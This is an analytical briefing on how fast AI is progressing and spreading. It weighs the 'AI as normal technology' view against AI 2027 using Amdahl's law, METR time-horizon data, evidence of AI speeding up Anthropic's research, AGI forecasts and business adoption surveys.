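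The consequences of an error help explain which products succeed first. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan debate how much such obstacles will slow AI down. Narayanan says he finds AI research assistants more useful than shopping agents because he can check a research assistant's report, while a shopping agent spends money. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), he and Kapoor have since helped write a paper urging developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

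### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If a share *s* of the work runs *k* times faster and the rest keeps its old pace, the whole runs this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a permit for a new power line takes 100 days. AI does 80 days' worth of reading and drafting ten times faster, which cuts that part to 8 days, but a public consultation still takes the other 20. The permit now takes 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times faster. If AI could do 99 of the 100 days' work ten times faster, the permit would take 10.9 days, or about 9.2 times faster.

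| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI can do 80% of the work, making it ten times better raises the overall speed by only a third. At 99%, the same improvement makes the whole process more than five times faster. This is why impressive new models can disappoint the firms that buy them, and why that disappointment is a poor guide to what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. Both sides can accept this formula, but they differ on how much of the work AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the share to stay well below 100% for decades in most of the economy, while in *AI 2027* it approaches 100% in AI research within a few years.

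The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that AI's hardest problems limit how transformative it can be. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide adds that AI often speeds up work that isn't the bottleneck. Earlier software has already made much office work quick, so the remaining delays usually come from regulation or other outside constraints.

The formula treats the process as fixed, but real processes can change. A government in a hurry could shorten the consultation, which would speed up the permit without any better AI. Faster work can also create more work. If objectors use AI to file ten times as many objections, the planning office may be no faster than before. The guide describes similar arms races in legal services and scientific research, where productivity gains help competitors keep up with each other without doing society much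 good.

The share of a job that AI can do is also hard to estimate. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they do within five years. Narayanan's slides show that radiology is projected to grow for decades. Narayanan doesn't attribute this to any particular skill at which radiologists beat AI, and suspects that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, an estimate that AI can do 80% of a job's listed tasks could miss much of what the employer pays for.

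### Does greater capability bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that it matters more than intelligence. An AI might draft a perfect order for moving troops, but the troops won't move unless officers accept it. People also decide whether to give an AI passwords, a budget or control of machinery. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor envision a world where controlling AI in this way is a growing part of human work.

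*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in 2026, replies that intelligence and power have historically gone together. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire clever people, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. The critique also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not usefully more intelligent than people who work with it, because treating the human and the AI as one unit credits every improvement in the AI to the human. In chess, a human with a computer could once beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer added anything.

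Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual because raw computing speed decides the outcome. They think that in many other areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the critique, these predictions have already proved false or soon will. The persuasion prediction is narrower than it sounds, because an AI could be very persuasive in general and still fail to get people to act against their own interests.

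Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so there is little reason to think we are near any limit. The guide answers that human ability depends mostly on tools, which now include AI. That is a fair reply about people who have such tools, but it doesn't settle how much the people contribute. The critique's best example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where humans had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Human performance was clearly far below the ceiling, although the power gained from AlphaFold's success went to the biologists who used it rather than to the system itself.

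People may also willingly hand power to AI. Ajeya Cotra suggested to Narayanan that competition could leave human chief executives nominally in charge while AI made all their decisions. He replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", over decades, but was not sure it would be dangerous, and compared it to running a company that depends on the internet. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* reasonably asks what is normal about this. For a ministry, the word matters less than whether anyone could still take the decisions back. If every competitor relies on AI, a company that stops using it may go bankrupt, even though it has the legal right to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view is as much a prescription as a prediction, so human control is partly something they want governments to secure, not an outcome officials can assume.

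Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that AGI is a milestone, and contrast it with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion proved to its makers that it worked, and its use quickly affected a war and then the world order. They argue that AGI would have no such moment, because its importance would depend on products, users and laws that didn't exist yet. They conclude that people will be able to tell only in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

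This is a good reason for the ministry not to wait for an announcement, but thresholds may still matter. The bomb was less visible to rivals than the contrast implies. The Soviet Union kept its first test in 1949 secret, and the United States found out by collecting radioactive particles from the air. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They say such thresholds are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

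### Can AI get round the slow stages?

A sufficiently capable AI could do much of the adapting itself. It could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, redesign the jobs around it and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay was sceptical that AI could write the connecting software, because social media companies still need roughly a million lines of code around the models that choose what users see. Needing that much code is certainly a smaller obstacle if AI can write it, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the evidence is out of date because AI now writes so much code, including about 90% of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

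Adaptation takes more than writing. AI can draft a new liability law in a minute, but a parliament still has to pass it. AI could probably speed up adaptation most where a single owner can change everything at once. A new law firm built around AI, with no old staff or contracts, could take clients from firms still deciding how to adapt, but nobody can set up a rival air traffic control system in the same way.

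Another reply accepts that most of the economy will change slowly but denies that this settles the question. Cotra told Narayanan that they were asking different questions. AI will replace the last human job only when the most cautious hospital or law firm adopts it, but she wants to know where the first explosive consequences will appear. She worries most about companies applying AI almost exclusively to AI research, so that outsiders see little until very late. Such a company is both developer and customer, so it can design the product, adopt it and reorganise around it under one management, with no patients or regulators to satisfy.

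Narayanan answered that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the AI companies. He is probably right about broad economic growth. His argument is less convincing for the balance of power, which a few capabilities could change without involving most of the economy, although any new weapons would still take time to build.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that most of these delays don't apply to harmful uses, but they think defenders can keep up. In their reply to Thompson, also on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, they point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unexpected inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have outdone humans at this for years and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan still don't expect the AI transition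 to be smooth by default. The early internet wasn't either, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Restricting access to the best models would give defenders at most a few months, they think, because freely downloadable models are not far behind. They therefore want governments to use those months, and a great deal of money, to build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them.

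Resilience has to spread through the same slow institutions as everything else. A hospital that needs ten years to reorganise around AI may also need years to replace its vulnerable computers, while an attacker can start on the day a model appears. The more accurate Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion is, the more worrying this gap becomes. They partly acknowledge this problem, calling government work on resilience underwhelming so far and blaming the weakness of the American state. The gap is probably smaller for biological attacks, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can obstruct. Even so, Narayanan told Cotra that he could support some version of a pause in AI development if a trial showed that AI could guide school students through making smallpox and if a pause would keep that ability from attackers.

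### What did the two camps agree in November 2025?

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by the two teams published in Asterisk in November 2025, makes two conditional claims that considerably narrow their disagreement. It also includes some dated predictions and a list of policies.

They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI automates one task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and something else becomes the bottleneck. The same is true of AI research, so it would speed up, but not dramatically. They also agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to whatever task remained. In the formula, the share of work that AI can speed up would approach 100%, leaving no slower part for people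 to move to.

Each claim has a qualification. *AI 2027* expects AI to stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, particularly if AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all. The claim about strong AGI covers only deployed systems. If a company built strong AGI in 2029 and kept it for its own research, or if regulators kept it out of hospitals and courts, the two camps could again disagree about diffusion.

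Still, much depends on whether developers can build strong AGI in the laboratory alone. *AI 2027* says that they probably can, and that strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI of any kind as a property of a system and its surroundings together. They think developers can build it only through long experience with real organisations, so the pace of those organisations would limit how fast developers could progress. They admit in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

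AI development and real-world use overlap more than either side's summary suggests. A frontier developer already has millions of users and thousands of employees who give its models real work, so it might get a lot of the experience it needs without waiting for hospitals to reorganise. But this work teaches a model far more about programming and office tasks than about running a hospital ward.

The argument therefore depends on whether skills transfer from one setting to another. Narayanan told Cotra that his view would be weakened if training on games produced strong performance on open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations. He would find an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Evidence that AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums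 of money would also count against his view. The head of planning could reasonably ask whoever covers the companies to look for these signs, which by the guide's reasoning would be much more informative than the launch of another impressive model.

The joint essay's claim that AI before strong AGI would mostly be a tool, unable to operate autonomously for long periods, has already weakened. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement because the prompt ran to thousands of lines and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Students often build toy operating systems, so the agents might also have copied or remembered existing ones. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still accepted that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents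 can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Building an operating system is a favourable task for agents because there are many public examples to learn from and a machine can test whether the code runs. The experiment is much weaker evidence that an agent could enter an unfamiliar organisation and learn a job there.

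## What do the measurements of AI progress show?

Both camps want to know how long AI can work without help. The most widely cited evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will be a big deal. The ministry's analysts will come across METR's chart, which is easy to misread.

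### How does METR measure a time horizon?

METR has more than a hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of them as quickly as they can, and uses the successful attempts to estimate how long each task typically takes. An AI agent then tries each task six times. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve to the results to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This length is the time a person needs, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

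The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls with length. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, relays an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's report. The 80% horizon is much shorter because success falls gradually with task length, so the model still sometimes fails on quite short tasks. These figures put *k* at about 0.8. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, GPT-5 would be 95% reliable only on those that take a person less than four minutes.

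When a model fails a task, having it try again often doesn't help. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (January 2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. It says Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later.

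In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks in the original collection took people about 16 hours. When a model completes nearly everything, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies beyond the longest tasks, so the estimate depends on a handful of results near the end. One faulty task or a few lucky attempts could move the estimate by many hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because someone has to spend a week or more on each before METR knows how long it takes.

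On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

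### How soon would AI complete a month's work?

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon would have to double log₂(167/12) times, or about 3.8 times. The date then depends on which doubling time continues:

| Doubling time | Basis | Months needed | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 11 | January 2027 |
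| 4 months | Anthropic's reading | 15 | May 2027 |
| 7 months | METR's trend, 2019–2025 | 27 | May 2028 |

The November figure, taken as a 40-hour week, is 1.7 doublings above 12 hours. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about seven months after METR measured Opus 4.6, so each doubling took about four months. The middle row fits this best so far, but METR used a different set of tasks in November, and "about a week" is imprecise.

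These dates are for a model that fails half the time. If a company finds out only at the end that a month-long project has failed, an 80% success rate is a more useful standard, and many companies would want better than that. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Reaching a month from there would take 5.4 doublings, or until early 2028 at four months per doubling.

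The trend could also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. A developer can easily multiply its spending on this while it is small, but not once it takes up a large part of the budget. But if AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could keep shrinking.

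In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to calling any such trend exponential growth in capability, because nobody has a scale for AI on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer means the same change in temperature. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a much larger or smaller advance than going from one week to two. He is right that the chart can't show how much "better" AI has become, or whether its underlying progress is speeding up. But the ministry doesn't need to know this if it mainly wants to know when an agent could carry out a month-long cyber operation.

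### How much of this carries over to real work?

Narayanan and Kapoor think most AI benchmarks have little *construct validity*, meaning that they don't measure well what people use them to measure. In the joint Asterisk essay, they expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team accepted that scores and usefulness differ but thought the difference was smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor did. The team gave particular weight to RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of tasks that METR uses, as evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

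METR acknowledges that the people it times don't know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours but might take someone who wrote the code much less. A program also marks most of the results, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when its staff judged the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

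METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are hard to mark automatically and therefore hard to teach through reinforcement learning. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

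AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do the work of the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported in November that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

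The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasters have been badly misled. He estimates that the time horizon on real work, at 80% success, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times higher. Some of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks might take an insider as little as a tenth of the time they took METR's testers. Even that would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

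Naam also argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A rough calculation from OpenAI's own figures suggests why people can look at the same company and disagree. Fitting the curve above to the four success rates, with typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
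|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changes. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming dependable at short ones. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the data, and OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But if the pattern is real, the company gets much more research done because its experts can discard the failures, while a hospital that needs dependable letters gains very little.

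### How are the joint essay's predictions doing?

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI might *saturate* most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, meaning that it would match or beat human experts on them. They thought that a single system might do this on all the capability benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, without special tuning for each. They even included ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that tests how efficiently a system learns new skills.

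Much of this progress has come early. By Anthropic's account, models' scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real bugs in published software, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. Their scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research results, rose from 20% to saturation in fifteen months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 and took about half as many actions per level as people.

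The same model scored 62.7% when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, used its standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. The higher score came from a harness with features that rival developers could not use. The lower figure is therefore fairer for comparing companies, while the higher one better indicates what OpenAI could get the model to do. At the launch, OpenAI's president suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation replied that scoring near the maximum on its puzzles doesn't prove this, because the puzzles are closed and predictable in a way the real world is not.

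The joint essay also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction now looks less likely to hold. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and recovered about 23% of the performance that weak supervision loses. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed and ran all the experiments themselves.

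It is debatable whether this counts as independent discovery, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer well to full-sized models. In November, METR found that models were weakest at choosing worthwhile problems. The answer may become clear sooner in mathematics than in other sciences, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language line by line. Specialists still have to check a proof written in ordinary prose, even after a company announces it. The prediction's deadline is also more than two years away.

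### Is AI speeding up its own development?

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both depend on AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gave evidence that this had started. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard test, Anthropic asks Claude to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

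Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen poorly, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's choice to the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. Because Anthropic selected moments when the human choice was poor, the 64% doesn't show that Claude generally chooses better than researchers do. The improvement since November is more informative.

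Better tools for researchers don't necessarily make models improve faster. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying whether they had done so there, with access to unreleased models and internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, which implies that without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times its old pace.

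The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks to compare models that never took the same tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4.

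Other versions of the index show less acceleration. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal scores have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam says that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This fits METR's trend well but only weakly confirms it, because the index and the horizons both rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

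In November, OpenAI proposed another measure, *perplexity*, which is roughly how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure, despite being nearly three years newer and far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture. But perplexity improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so OpenAI's initial training has started to advance again.

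Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion about Anthropic, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details would show others how to go faster, according to a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell how much. Anthropic's own estimates had already been rising. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company put the speedup at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a later estimate of 1.7, which left out the newest unreleased models.

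Others doubt that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam thinks much of it came from catching up with the leading developers. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not grow faster than before. Both findings can be true, because companies also spend money on staff, data and small experiments. METR's work is better evidence about Anthropic because its researchers saw the company's internal records, but outsiders cannot reproduce it.

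AI seems to speed up individual researchers much more than the company as a whole. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain overall. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process runs twice as fast. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the process would run only about 2.2 times as fast, so large further gains would require AI to take over more of the remaining work.

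Research that runs twice as fast is not yet an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic stayed at double speed for three years, it would make as much progress as it would have made in six years at its old speed. If its speed doubled again each year, to four times and then eight, it would make 14 years' worth. One year of data isn't enough to tell which of these is happening. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

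Anthropic would meet its formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if its models improved twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause. The company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

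This evidence makes some feedback loop likely, but its strength is uncertain. The ministry should treat the evidence as a serious reason to monitor the frontier developers, but not as proof that one of them will pull ahead of its rivals, who may be speeding up too.

### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because people are forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main forecasts for RAND. Language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The table combines forecasts from this review with the medians that three of the *AI 2027* authors gave in the joint essay.

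| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three *AI 2027* authors, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own tests | About 2033 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| The same 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The two answers from the same survey are 69 years apart. The researchers surveyed may have thought that many jobs would survive long after machines could do them, or they may have reacted to the wording. Sarma and colleagues also define "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently, in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as machines that do most professions as well as a typical person.

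The survey's respondents also answered before almost all the progress described here, and their estimate of 2047 was already 13 years earlier than the estimate from a 2022 survey. The Metaculus forecast has moved from about 2070 to 2033 since 2020. But the three *AI 2027* authors, whose medians in April 2025 were 2028, 2031 and 2031, had all moved them later by November.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of experts about AI's effects on society as well as its abilities. The median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that forecast too, since electricity would fit that description. The experts disagreed much more about specific achievements. A quarter put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30%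 or less.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The review traces their disagreements to capability, diffusion and takeoff.

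The **capability** question is whether larger versions of today's systems, with modest improvements, will be enough for AGI. People who think so point out that performance has risen predictably with computing power over several orders of magnitude. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that language models don't understand how the world works and can't plan, and that AGI will need a different design. The steady doubling of time horizons supports the first view. The poor results on judgement are what sceptics would expect, but they might also reflect the difficulty of training AI on tasks that no program can mark.

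Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team mainly about diffusion, and benchmarks provide little evidence about it. Someone can accept the fastest trend on METR's chart and still not expect economic change until the 2040s.

**Takeoff** is how quickly AI would go from human-level to far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of research speeds up later progress. Under many assumptions, it takes a few years to go from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace researchers. But the result depends heavily on how much research AI can automate and how fast. Nobody had good measurements of either when Davidson built the model in 2023. METR's study of Anthropic is an early attempt to measure both.

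## What has AI changed so far in firms and jobs?

Surveys, payrolls and archives of computer code are better evidence of AI's diffusion than benchmarks. Economists have used them to study how much AI is used and how it affects output and employment, though most of their data end between April and October 2026. They have found large effects on individual tasks, much smaller effects on what firms release, and very little effect on total employment.

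### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau runs the most useful regular survey. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 businesses, rotating the sample so that each business answers once every twelve weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

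Firms have predicted their own AI adoption quite well. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that just over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and the Census figures for actual use in June were 20.6% and 21.7%. An analyst could therefore check firms' survey answers about the next six months for early signs of a sudden rise in adoption.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to software developer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to that question in September 2025. By February 2026, about 30% said yes to a broader question. Large firms can hardly have changed that much in five months, so most of the difference probably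 comes from uses such as drafting emails. In October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. The new wording made no obvious difference, and the next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

A count of firms also gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Most of them used it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions.

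AI use in health care was slightly above the national average in early October, at 27.6%, although hospitals have good reasons to be careful. The figure doesn't show that doctors have handed risky decisions to AI, because a clinic that uses it only for appointment letters counts as a user.

Surveys of other groups give much higher figures. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. More than a third of respondents worked at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue. Among these large companies, the share expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Ministers are most likely to hear from big companies, so a ministry that relied on their accounts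 would overestimate how widely AI is used.

In the same survey, only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, even though 80% said it made them personally more productive. People may overestimate their own gains. Real gains may also go into work that doesn't raise profits, or reach customers as lower prices when competitors have the same tools. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and McKinsey has a commercial interest in the gap between productivity and profit because it sells advice on closing it.

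### Why is AI companies' revenue growing so much faster?

Rapid revenue growth at the frontier developers does not rule out slow diffusion, because spending per customer can grow very fast even if the number of customers does not.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that set no limit on its staff's use of AI. Its spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Part of that increase came from developers switching from another tool, whose cost the figures leave out. The Census Bureau would still have counted the company as one firm using AI in both months.

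Small businesses pay far less for AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, and The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73% of those using AI paid nothing or less than $100 a month. One developer at the software company brought in more revenue than eight such businesses would at $100 a month each. The graduates are not typical of small firms, since 86% of them used AI, compared with about a quarter of firms in the Census survey. Only 18% of the graduates who used AI had fully integrated it into their main operations.

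Revenue is therefore good evidence that some customers find AI worth paying for, but poor evidence of how many firms have changed how they work. It also doesn't measure output. At the software company, spending per developer rose about twentyfold, while code changes submitted per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

### How much more do firms produce?

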